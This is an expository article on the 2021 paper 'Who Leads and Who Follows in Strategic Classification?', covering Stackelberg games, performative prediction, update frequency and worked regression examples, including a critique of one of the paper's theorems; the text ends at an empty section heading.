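# "Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues

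## Before 2021: the decision-maker always moves first

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* is a machine-learning paper written for NeurIPS 2021 by Tijana Zrnic, Eric Mazumdar, Shankar Sastry and Michael I. Jordan at the University of California, Berkeley. It concerns organisations that use a predictive model to make decisions about people, and people who change their data to get a better decision. Its main result is that whichever side updates more slowly becomes the leader of the game between them, and that in some standard regression problems both sides do better when the people lead. According to her Stanford University page, Zrnic received her doctorate from Berkeley in 2023 and is now an assistant professor of statistics and of management science and engineering.

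Strategic classification is the study of prediction when people change their features (the recorded facts a model takes as input) to get a more favorable prediction. The usual example is a bank that lends based on a credit score. Applicants who know how the score works can sign up for many credit cards, which raises the score with little effort and without changing their ability to repay. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that creditworthy people also routinely open credit lines to raise their scores. The bank learned its rule from old records, and the pattern in those records becomes less predictive once applicants try to match it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

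### Leaders and followers

The field treats this as a game between a decision-maker, which trains and deploys the model, and agents, the people whose outcomes the model predicts. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move and responds. The follower's best response is the action that minimises its own loss, given the leader's move. A sensible leader therefore considers how the follower would respond to each option before choosing one. A Nash equilibrium, which requires no order of moves, is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own action.

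A small game with invented numbers shows why it matters who moves first. The bank chooses a low or a high cut-off for its score, and the applicants, treated as one player, either leave their files alone or open extra credit cards. Each cell gives the bank's loss first and the applicants' loss second, and lower is better.

| | Applicants leave files alone | Applicants open cards |
|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
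| High cut-off | 4, 5 | 1, 3 |

If applicants leave their files alone, the low cut-off sorts them correctly, while the high one is bad for both sides because it turns away good borrowers. If applicants open cards, the low cut-off lets bad risks through. The high one roughly restores the sorting, but everyone has to make extra effort.

Suppose the bank leads. Applicants will open cards whichever cut-off it picks, because doing so reduces their loss from 2 to 1 at the low cut-off and from 5 to 3 at the high one. The bank therefore picks the high cut-off and loses 1, while the applicants lose 3. These moves are also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the applicants lead. If they open cards, the bank answers with the high cut-off and they lose 3. If they leave their files alone, the bank answers with the low cut-off and they lose only 2, so they choose this option and the bank's loss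 falls to 0. Both sides do better here when the applicants lead, but in other games a player may prefer either role. The applicants also have to stick to their move, since opening cards at the low cut-off would reduce their loss to 1.

### Rules that survive gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) sets out the basic model, in which the bank leads. The paper calls the leader Jury and the follower Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that answers $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). Contestant has true features $x$, knows $f$, and may present altered features $\Delta(x)$ at a cost $c(x, \Delta(x))$. Jury's payoff is the probability that $f(\Delta(x))$ matches $h(x)$, the correct label for the original features. Contestant's payoff is the expected value of $f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth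 2, so Contestant alters his features only if he can reach an accepted point at a cost of less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. Parents can buy books to get their children in. If a place is worth the price of twenty books to a family, a school that wants homes with fifty books before any are bought for this purpose can set its bar at about seventy, and roughly the right families will clear it. This works because a family's cost of reaching the bar is just the price of the extra books. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and write them as $c(x,y) = \max\{0, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$. If reaching any accepted point is worth the cost to someone, reaching the lowest-cost one is too, so that point alone determines who gets in. Jury therefore only has to choose one threshold from labelled examples, and an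 efficient algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, even where the correct rule $h$ is computationally hard to learn. For general costs, getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

Hardt and colleagues also tried the method on 7,076 real reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the reviews were spam. The method beat a standard linear classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming, and even when they deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong cost function. They simulated the gaming by computing how a spammer should respond, and scored the classifiers against those responses.

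A bank rarely knows what it costs each applicant to alter a file. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, drop that requirement and let the decision-maker learn by deploying one rule after another. In round $t$ it deploys a linear classifier $\beta_t$, an agent arrives with hidden true features and a hidden cost function, and the decision-maker observes only the altered features $\hat{x}_t(\beta_t)$ and, afterwards, the true label $y_t$. The yardstick is what they call Stackelberg regret:

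$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}_t(\beta_t) \;-\; \min_{\beta} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}_t(\beta)$$

Here $\mathrm{loss}_t(\beta)$ is the decision-maker's loss in round $t$ if it deploys $\beta$ and that round's agent responds to $\beta$. The second sum is the total loss of the best single classifier in hindsight. It is calculated from how agents would have responded to that classifier, rather than from the responses they actually made, because if the bank had used a different rule, the applicants would have gamed that rule instead.

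The decision-maker sees its loss only for the classifier it deployed, so the algorithm adds a small random change to each classifier and uses the resulting loss to estimate which direction reduces the loss. For a suitable family of costs, which includes squared distance, total regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{d}\,n^{3/4}$ for $d$ features and $n$ rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. Leaving constants aside, it falls by a factor of ten over ten thousand rounds, whereas it could fall by a factor of a hundred if no agents were strategic.

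Dong and colleagues let only the bad cases, such as spammers, change their features, because they did not want a spam filter that reaches its best accuracy only if honest senders rewrite their emails too.

### Who pays for a robust rule

That worry is general. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone scoring 50 or more qualifies. A cut-off of 50 is perfectly accurate unless people game their scores. If they do, the decision-maker restores perfect accuracy by raising the cut-off to 52, but qualified people just above 50 must then spend effort to get the acceptance they were already due.

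Milli and colleagues measure this cost. Their social burden is the expected cost that a person who deserves a positive decision must pay to get one:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' : f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right]$$

They assume that improving one's apparent chances always costs something and that worsening them is free. Every classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on the probability that a person is a true positive. Without gaming, the best threshold is 0.5. Once people respond strategically, the decision-maker can get more accuracy than 0.5 gives only by raising the threshold, and they prove that this also increases the burden on the people classified. The best threshold for a decision-maker who moves first is the highest in the sensible range, with the most accuracy and the most burden. The Nash equilibria form an interval with this threshold as its upper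 end, so every other Nash equilibrium imposes less burden.

The burden also falls unevenly. Using 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under a simple assumed cost for raising a score by one point, each increase in the lending threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The difference in scores was observed in the data, but the size of the widening depends on the assumed cost.

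Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study groups that face different costs of gaming. A decision-maker who must use one rule for both groups wrongly accepts some members of the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects some members of the other. Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. In one worked example, the correct cut-offs are 0.4 for the advantaged group and 0.3 for the disadvantaged one. Without subsidies, the decision-maker sets its threshold at about 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly and lets in some unqualified members of the other. When it can subsidise the disadvantaged group, it pays about 44 per cent of that group's costs and raises the threshold to about 0.546. It then rejects disadvantaged applicants between 0.3 and 0.348, all of them qualified, and those who get in pay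 more than before despite the subsidy. The advantaged group is also worse off, and only the decision-maker gains.

### Performative prediction

All of these models derive people's behavior from a cost function, known or hidden. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes only the resulting data, without modeling individuals. If the decision-maker deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, the population produces data with distribution $D(\theta)$. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), this framework differs from the rest of the field mainly in replacing people's utility functions with smoothness assumptions about how the data respond. Strategic classification is the special case in which $D(\theta)$ comes from best responses, but the framework also covers predictions that change outcomes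 directly. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The quantity to minimise is the performative risk, the expected loss $\ell$ on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

The parameter $\theta$ appears in both the loss and the distribution, but ordinary training accounts only for its effect on the loss. A performatively optimal model minimises $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$, which includes both effects. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the distribution it induces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. In strategic classification, a decision-maker who leads would choose the performatively optimal model. A performatively stable model and the agents' response to it form a Nash equilibrium, because each side is best-responding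 to the other.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + bX + \varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction affects the outcome. Under squared loss the stable model is $\theta = b/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = b/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $b = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable value is 0.25, where the predicted probabilities are exactly right and the loss is 0.1875. The optimal value is about 0.33, where the predictions are slightly overconfident but the loss is only about 0.183, because the overconfidence makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

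In practice organisations mostly just retrain. They collect data under the current model $\theta_t$, fit the best model $\theta_{t+1}$ to it, deploy that and repeat. For the coin, starting from zero, this gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the population. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, in earth mover's distance (the least total work needed to reshape one distribution into the other).
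- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. The gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, a floor on how sharply it curves upward around its minimum.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and the condition keeps this factor below one. If a population overreacts, retraining can cycle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts a half or more and 1 when it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The condition is tight, since for any $\varepsilon$ at or above $\gamma/\beta$, retraining never converges on some problems. If the loss also changes with the data at a rate of at most $L_z$, every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, so retraining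 ends near the leader's best choice when people are not very responsive.

### The missing clock

$D(\theta)$ does not depend on time. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model produce the same data on two different dates, whatever people were doing before it was deployed. Hardt's Contestant and Dong's strategic agents likewise best-respond immediately. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), which studies people who have to guess at a secret classifier, notes that virtually all methods at the time assumed a best response to the actual classifier. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), the common formulation is still a Stackelberg game in which the person classified always best-responds.

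Dong and colleagues cite an exception, earlier work by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer in which the two sides move simultaneously and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Milli and colleagues doubted that real people best-respond, citing self-published romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations and got better at it over time. They suggested that the institution raise its threshold gradually, but the institution would still move first and people would still react. If people adapt instantly, they catch up with each model before the next one arrives, so the decision-maker leads however often it retrains. Zrnic and colleagues let people take time to adapt, which makes the speed of retraining matter.

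## The 2021 model: the slower side becomes the leader

Zrnic and colleagues let the two players in strategic classification, the agents and the decision-maker, act at different frequencies. The agents look at the deployed model at fixed intervals, such as once a week, and change their data if that helps them. The decision-maker knows how often they do this, for instance because it monitors how fast its incoming data shift, and chooses how often to update its model. A proactive decision-maker updates its model more slowly than the agents adapt, and a reactive one updates faster. In all the earlier models, where people respond at once, the decision-maker is implicitly proactive.

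### Losses, best responses and epochs

The decision-maker chooses model parameters $\theta$. The agents' combined change to their data is $\mu$, so the model treats them as a single player, which is a large assumption when they are thousands of separate people. Their choice determines the distribution $\mathcal{P}(\mu)$ of the records $z = (x, y)$, each a set of features and an outcome. The two expected losses are

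$$L(\mu,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{P}(\mu)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad R(\mu,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{P}(\mu)}\,r(z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the decision-maker's loss on one record, usually a prediction error, and $r$ is the agents' loss, which is high when they get a prediction they dislike. The best responses are

$$\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta) = \arg\min_\mu R(\mu,\theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu) = \arg\min_\theta L(\mu,\theta)$$

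A leader's Stackelberg risk is its loss once the other side has best-responded:

$$\mathrm{SR}_L(\theta) = L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta), \qquad \mathrm{SR}_R(\mu) = R(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu))$$

The decision-maker's equilibrium is the model $\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}$ that minimises $\mathrm{SR}_L$, together with the agents' best response to it. The agents' equilibrium is the action $\mu_{\mathrm{SE}}$ that minimises $\mathrm{SR}_R$, together with the model that best responds to it. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the best responses and both equilibria are unique. Neither side knows the other's loss function, so neither can work out its equilibrium in advance, and each has to learn by playing.

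Time is divided into epochs, each consisting of one update by the slower player followed by $\tau$ updates by the faster one. If agents adapt weekly and the model changes every 26 weeks, an epoch lasts half a year and $\tau$ is 26. If the model changes every four hours instead, an epoch lasts a week and $\tau$ is 42.

### Spammers and two kinds of filter

The running example in the paper is a spam filter. Spammers rewrite their emails once a week, and their loss falls as they get more clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they send 100,000 emails a week and can make them blatant or mild. People click on 4 per cent of the blatant emails that reach them and on 2 per cent of the mild ones. A filter that has learned from blatant spam lets through 5 per cent of blatant emails and 60 per cent of mild ones, while a filter that has learned from mild spam lets through 50 and 40 per cent. The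 weekly clicks are then:

| | Blatant emails | Mild emails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fitted to blatant spam | 200 | 1,200 |
| Filter fitted to mild spam | 2,000 | 800 |

Suppose the provider has deployed the filter fitted to mild spam. If that filter will stay in place for months, the spammers should send blatant emails and collect 2,000 clicks a week. A provider that foresaw this would have deployed the other filter and limited them to 1,200.

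If the provider retrains every few hours, the spammers won't get the 2,000 clicks. The filter adapts within hours of their switch to blatant emails, and they get about 200 clicks for the week. Mild emails get about 800 even after the filter has adapted to them, so mild is now the better choice. When the spammers decide, they see the same filter as they would with a slow provider, but this one will change within hours. Against a slow filter they should minimise $R(\mu,\theta)$ for the current $\theta$, and against a fast one $R(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{R}}(\mu))$, where $\theta_{\mathrm{R}}(\mu)$ is the model that their own choice will bring about.

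Zrnic and colleagues turn this into two conditions on the agents, both in terms of no-regret learning, which means that a learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Against a proactive decision-maker, the agents' actions $\mu_{t,1},\dots,\mu_{t,\tau}$ within epoch $t$ must satisfy

$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu_{t,1},\theta_t)+\dots+R(\mu_{t,\tau},\theta_t)\big] = R\big(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta_t),\theta_t\big) \tag{A1}$$

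Against a reactive one, their actions across epochs must satisfy

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu_1,\theta_{\mathrm{R}}(\mu_1))+\dots+R(\mu_T,\theta_{\mathrm{R}}(\mu_T))\big] = \min_\mu R(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{R}}(\mu)) \tag{A2}$$

A1 is easy to meet because the model stays fixed for the whole epoch. If the agents' loss is convex, plain gradient descent (repeatedly moving a little in the direction that lowers the loss) is enough. A2 is much harder to meet because it uses the Stackelberg regret of Dong and colleagues with the roles swapped. Spammers see only the clicks on the emails they sent, not how the filter would have responded to others. Bandit algorithms, which learn only from the results of the actions they try, can still satisfy A2 if the loss after the reaction has no jumps and the range of actions is bounded. Zrnic and colleagues think it hardly suitable to assume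 that real people run a well-specified algorithm, so they mostly require only that the averages converge to the right values.

### The proactive decision-maker

A decision-maker that wants to lead has to minimise $\mathrm{SR}_L$, but it cannot calculate the slope of that function without knowing how the agents respond. Zrnic and colleagues therefore use the same kind of trial-and-error method as Dong and colleagues, "gradient descent without a gradient", which works on a running estimate $\phi_t$ of the best parameters. Each epoch has four steps:

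1. Draw a random direction $u_t$ of length one and perturb the estimate slightly, to $\theta_t = \phi_t + \delta u_t$.
2. Deploy $\theta_t$ and leave it alone while the agents make their $\tau$ updates.
3. Observe the loss $L(\bar\mu_t,\theta_t)$, where $\bar\mu_t$ is the agents' average action over the epoch.
4. Move the estimate against the direction just tried, by an amount proportional to that loss:

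$$\phi_{t+1} = \Pi_\Theta\!\left(\phi_t - \eta_t\,\frac{d}{\delta}\,L(\bar\mu_t,\theta_t)\,u_t\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\eta_t$ is a step size, and $\Pi_\Theta$ moves the result back into the permitted set $\Theta$ if it falls outside.

The method estimates the slope from a single loss value and gets the direction right on average. Take a single parameter at $\phi = 1$, a loss of $\theta^2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Trying 1.1 gives a loss of 1.21 and a slope estimate of $+12.1$. Trying 0.9 gives a loss of 0.81 and an estimate of $-8.1$. Each estimate is far off, but their average is 2, which is exactly the slope of $\theta^2$ at 1. The individual estimates are noisy, and the noise grows as $\delta$ shrinks.

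Theorem 3.1 says how fast this works. It assumes that $\Theta$ and the agents' range of actions are bounded, that $L$ is bounded and changes at a limited rate with $\mu$, and that $\mathrm{SR}_L$ is convex and also changes at a limited rate. Convexity of the ordinary loss $\ell$ does not guarantee convexity of $\mathrm{SR}_L$, though both hold in the paper's regression examples. If the agents satisfy A1, then with suitable step sizes and a perturbation $\delta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$,

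$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SR}_L(\theta_t)] - \mathrm{SR}_L(\theta_{\mathrm{SE}})\big) = O\!\big(\sqrt{d}\;T^{3/4}\big)$$

The average regret per epoch therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate that Dong and colleagues obtained for agents who respond at once. This is slow because halving the average regret takes 16 times as many epochs, and the epochs are long by design. Going by this bound, a provider that changes its filter monthly and reaches some level of average regret after a year would need sixteen years in total to halve it.

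An appendix gives a weaker guarantee for the case where $\mathrm{SR}_L$ is not convex. In that case, the method ends at a point where a smoothed version of $\mathrm{SR}_L$ is flat, provided that the agents' distance from their best response goes to zero over time.

### How long does an epoch have to be?

Theorem 3.1 lets $\tau$ go to infinity, which no real decision-maker can do. Theorem 3.4 is supposed to remove that requirement. It has the agents run gradient descent with step size $\eta_\mu$, starting each epoch where they ended the last. Their loss must be smooth with constant $\beta$, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate, and it must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\gamma$, meaning that the slope is steep whenever the loss is well above its minimum. The best response must also shift at a limited rate as the model changes. Each update then multiplies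 the agents' excess loss by at most $1-\gamma\eta_\mu$. Writing $\kappa = \beta/\gamma$ for the condition number, the theorem requires

$$\tau > \frac{\log\kappa}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\gamma\eta_\mu)\big)}$$

With $\kappa = 10$ and $\gamma\eta_\mu = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 44.9, so $\tau$ must be at least 45. This makes $\alpha(\tau) = \sqrt{\kappa}\,(1-\gamma\eta_\mu)^{\tau/2}$ less than one. After each epoch, the agents' distance from their best response is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha(\tau)$ times what it was at the start. This factor is 0.997 with 45 updates, which guarantees almost no shrinkage, and about 0.31 with 90. Zrnic and colleagues conclude that a constant epoch length is enough for total regret of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$.

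A line-by-line check of the appendix suggests that this conclusion does not follow. The problem starts in the proof of Theorem 3.1. The update multiplies the observed loss by $d/\delta$, so it also multiplies any error in that loss caused by agents not having finished adapting. The proof keeps this factor on the main term but drops it from the error term. Since $\delta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$, the missing factor is of order $\sqrt{d}\,T^{1/4}$. The rate stated in Theorem 3.1 still holds, because the factor is finite for fixed $T$ and the error therefore still vanishes as $\tau$ goes to infinity.

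Theorem 3.4 cannot avoid the error. In its proof, the agents' distances from their best responses add up to order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ epochs. If that were right, restoring the factor $T^{1/4}$ would give $T^{3/4}$ and leave the rate unchanged. But the proof includes only the movement of the estimate $\phi_t$ between epochs, while the agents respond to $\theta_t$, which also contains a fresh random perturbation each epoch. The perturbations add a change of up to $2\delta$ per epoch, or order $T^{3/4}$ in total. Multiplying this by $d/\delta$ gives a term proportional to $T$, so the bound no longer shows that average regret shrinks.

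A simple example shows that the theorem is false, not just loosely proved. Let $L = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \mu$ and $R = \tfrac12(\mu-\theta)^2$ on a bounded range. The agents want to match the model, and the decision-maker wants $\theta$ near 1 but $\mu$ low. Once the agents match the model, the decision-maker's loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2 + \tfrac12$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. Suppose each agent update closes half the remaining gap between $\mu$ and $\theta$. The condition number is 1, so the theorem allows any epoch length, including a single update.

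After $\tau$ updates, the agents have completed only a fraction $1 - 2^{-\tau}$ of their adjustment to the latest perturbation, so the decision-maker underestimates their reaction by the remaining fraction, $2^{-\tau}$. The decision-maker's estimate settles around $2^{-\tau}$ instead of 0. With one update per epoch, it settles around 0.5, where the loss is 0.625 rather than the optimal 0.5, and more epochs don't close this gap. With ten updates per epoch, it settles at about 0.001.

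The repair only requires epochs to lengthen in proportion to $\log T$, because the leftover error falls geometrically with $\tau$. In the example with $\kappa = 10$, bringing $\alpha(\tau)$ down to $T^{-1/4}$ takes about 135 agent updates per epoch for a run of 10,000 epochs, and about 225 for 100 million. Zrnic reprints both proofs with the same omissions in her doctoral thesis, *Prediction and Statistical Inference in Feedback Loops* (2023).

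Two papers on closely related problems do take account of unfinished adaptation. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study a setting where, in each period, a fixed share of the population notices a new decision. For example, a city might reset its street-parking prices every quarter, and drivers take a while to change their habits. Their bound on the resulting bias includes a factor $d/\delta$ and falls geometrically with the length of the epoch. In *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, Liu, Li and Wai (2023) use almost the same update and let the length of the $k$-th epoch grow like $\log k$. They also give the early observations in an epoch less weight instead of throwing them away.

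The main claim for the proactive case therefore holds. A decision-maker learns to lead if it waits long enough between updates, and the necessary wait depends on how accurate it wants to be.

### The reactive decision-maker

Following is much simpler than leading. The decision-maker retrains on current data until its model is close to $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu_t)$, the best response to what the agents are doing now. In many settings, ordinary gradient descent achieves this without perturbations. Formally, for any fixed $\mu_t$, the model at the end of the epoch must converge to $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu_t)$ as $\tau$ grows.

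Lemma 3.5 draws the immediate consequence. If $R$ is continuous in $\theta$, then for every number of epochs $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(\mu_t,\theta_t)-\mathrm{SR}_R(\mu_t)\big)\Big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } \tau\to\infty$$

In the limit, the agents incur the leader's loss for each action they take, whether or not they know that they are leading. Suppose the spammers above don't know, and each week they send whatever would do best against the filter they see. When that filter is fitted to mild spam, they send blatant emails, hoping for 2,000 clicks, and get 200. The next week the filter is fitted to blatant spam, so they send mild emails, hoping for 1,200 clicks, and get 800. They keep alternating and average 500 clicks a week, when mild emails every week would have brought 800.

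Theorem 3.6 adds the learning. The agents must satisfy A2 and choose from a bounded and closed set. Their next action must also depend continuously on everything that has happened so far, apart from an independent source of randomness, and both Stackelberg risks must change at a limited rate. Then

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{SR}_R(\mu_t) = \mathrm{SR}_R(\mu_{\mathrm{SE}})$$

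and the decision-maker's average loss converges in the same way to its loss at the agents' equilibrium. The proof compares the agents' actual actions with those they would have taken against a decision-maker that best-responds perfectly. In the first epoch the two are identical. From then on, continuity keeps a small error in the model from turning into a large change in the agents' next action, so the two sequences merge as $\tau$ grows.

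This is a weaker kind of result than Theorem 3.1. It has no rate, so we can't use it to work out how many weeks the spammers need or how often the filter has to retrain. The theorem also takes the limit of an infinitely fast filter within each week before letting the number of weeks grow. This leaves open whether, at 42 retrainings a week, small errors would build up over several years. The continuity assumption is also more restrictive than it sounds, because it excludes a spammer who switches to a new template whenever clicks fall below 1,000.

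The argument depends most on A2, which requires agents to learn how the model will react to actions they have not yet taken, using only the outcomes of actions they have taken. Zrnic and colleagues point to signs that people do learn to anticipate algorithms. Researchers have observed ride-hailing drivers logging off together to create an apparent shortage, then returning once the platform's pricing algorithm had raised fares. This shows that agents can deliberately move first, but not that they find the best first move.

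Leading and following can produce quite different outcomes. In the example with $L = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\mu$, a reactive decision-maker always returns to $\theta = 1$ and the agents match it, so its loss is 1, but it could have had a loss of 0.5 by leading. It should slow down in that game, but in others it does better by following.

### Where performative prediction fits

The proactive half of this fits neatly into performative prediction. If the agents have time to best-respond to each model, the data depend on the model alone, and the distribution is

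$$D(\theta) = \mathcal{P}(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta))$$

The performative risk $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ is then the same function as $\mathrm{SR}_L(\theta)$, so the decision-maker's equilibrium is the performatively optimal model. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) draws the same parallel for any $D(\theta)$ that one can interpret as a best response.

When the decision-maker is reactive, $D(\theta)$ no longer adequately describes the data, because the data depend on what the agents have learned about the decision-maker's habits as well as on the model in place. If spammers settle on their emails on Monday, the filter running on Tuesday is a result of those emails rather than their cause. Two providers could run the same filter today and receive different spam because one is known to retrain every few hours and the other is not.

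As *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had already studied update frequency in performative prediction in 2020. They compared "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every observation, with "lazy" deployment, which collects many observations first. In their setting, the population has no memory and responds to each model immediately, so the schedule affects how retraining converges but not who leads.

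Zrnic has placed the 2021 result both inside and outside performative prediction. Zrnic (2022), in *Dynamics of Predictions and Decision-Making*, an online lecture for Caltech, presented it as part of the study of performativity. The abstract describes a setting "where performativity arises from the aggregate behavior of strategic agents" and calls the learner's update rate crucial to describing their behavior. In her thesis a year later, the same material opens a chapter titled "Beyond Performative Prediction", where she contrasts a learner who picks $\theta$ and receives $D(\theta)$ with a population that picks a distribution $D$ and receives a model $\theta(D)$. The first description suits the proactive case and the second the reactive one, so which applies to a given platform depends on how often it retrains compared with how often its users adapt.

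## The 2021 examples: why both sides can gain when the agents lead

Zrnic and colleagues work through two standard prediction problems, linear and logistic regression. In both, the decision-maker does at least as well by following, and the agents do at least as well by leading. A decision-maker that can choose who leads therefore loses nothing by following in these problems, even though leading would let it plan for the agents' reaction.

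### Linear regression

Suppose a college predicts applicants' first-year grades from an entrance test. Coaching can raise a test score by up to $B$ standard deviations but has no effect on grades. Every applicant gets as much coaching as possible if the college keeps its formula fixed for years, but applicants as a group have a reason to get less if the college refits the formula constantly.

The general version has several features. The original features $x_0$ are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance one, and the outcome is $y = x_0^\top\beta + \xi$, where $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. All agents shift their features by the same vector $\mu$, of length at most $B$, which doesn't change their outcomes. The decision-maker predicts $x^\top\theta$ from the shifted features $x = x_0 + \mu$, and its loss is half the squared error. The agents want a high average prediction,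 so $R(\mu,\theta) = -\mu^\top\theta$.

The prediction error is $x_0^\top(\beta-\theta) + \xi - \mu^\top\theta$. Squaring it and taking the average gives

$$L(\mu,\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac12\|\beta-\theta\|^2 + \frac12(\mu^\top\theta)^2$$

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second is the loss from using weights other than the true ones, and the third is the loss from predicting everyone too high by $\mu^\top\theta$.

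**The decision-maker leads.** For any fixed $\theta$, the agents do best by moving the full distance $B$ in the direction of $\theta$, which raises the average prediction by $B\|\theta\|$. The decision-maker therefore minimises

$$\mathrm{SR}_L(\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac12\|\beta-\theta\|^2 + \frac{B^2}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta_{\mathrm{SE}} = \beta/(1+B^2)$. The decision-maker's loss above noise is then $\|\beta\|^2B^2/\big(2(1+B^2)\big)$, and the agents gain $\|\beta\|B/(1+B^2)$.

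**The agents lead.** For any fixed $\mu$, the decision-maker's best response solves $(I+\mu\mu^\top)\theta = \beta$. Multiplying both sides by $\mu^\top$ gives the agents' gain:

$$\mu^\top\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu) = \frac{\mu^\top\beta}{1+\|\mu\|^2}$$

Agents who move a distance $C$ gain the most by moving in the direction of $\beta$, and their gain is $\|\beta\|\,C/(1+C^2)$. The gain rises until $C = 1$ and then falls, because past that point the decision-maker reduces its weights faster than the agents add to their features. The agents therefore move by $m = \min(1,B)$, and the decision-maker's loss above noise is $\|\beta\|^2m^2/\big(2(1+m^2)\big)$.

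These formulas make up Proposition 4.1. With $\|\beta\| = 1$ they give the following values.

| Movement budget $B$ | Who leads | Decision-maker's loss above noise | Agents' gain | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Either | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | Decision-maker | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 2 | Agents | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | Decision-maker | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 |
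| 10 | Agents | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

For budgets up to 1, it makes no difference who leads. Above 1, both sides do strictly better when the agents lead, and the agents also move less. With a budget of 10 and the college in the lead, the test is nearly worthless to the college, whose loss is close to the 0.5 it would incur by ignoring the test. The applicants also do worse, because the college gives little weight to a test they can manipulate so easily.

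At $B = 2$, the college gives the test a weight of 0.2 when it leads and ends up with a weight of 0.5 when it follows. A leading college can't get the better result that comes from following by announcing a weight of 0.5 and keeping it, because applicants would then move by 2 and gain 1.0, and the college's loss above noise would be 0.625. Applicants hold back only if they expect the weight to fall when they all move further. A single applicant can't affect the weight, and so has no reason to hold back.

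### Why following costs the decision-maker nothing

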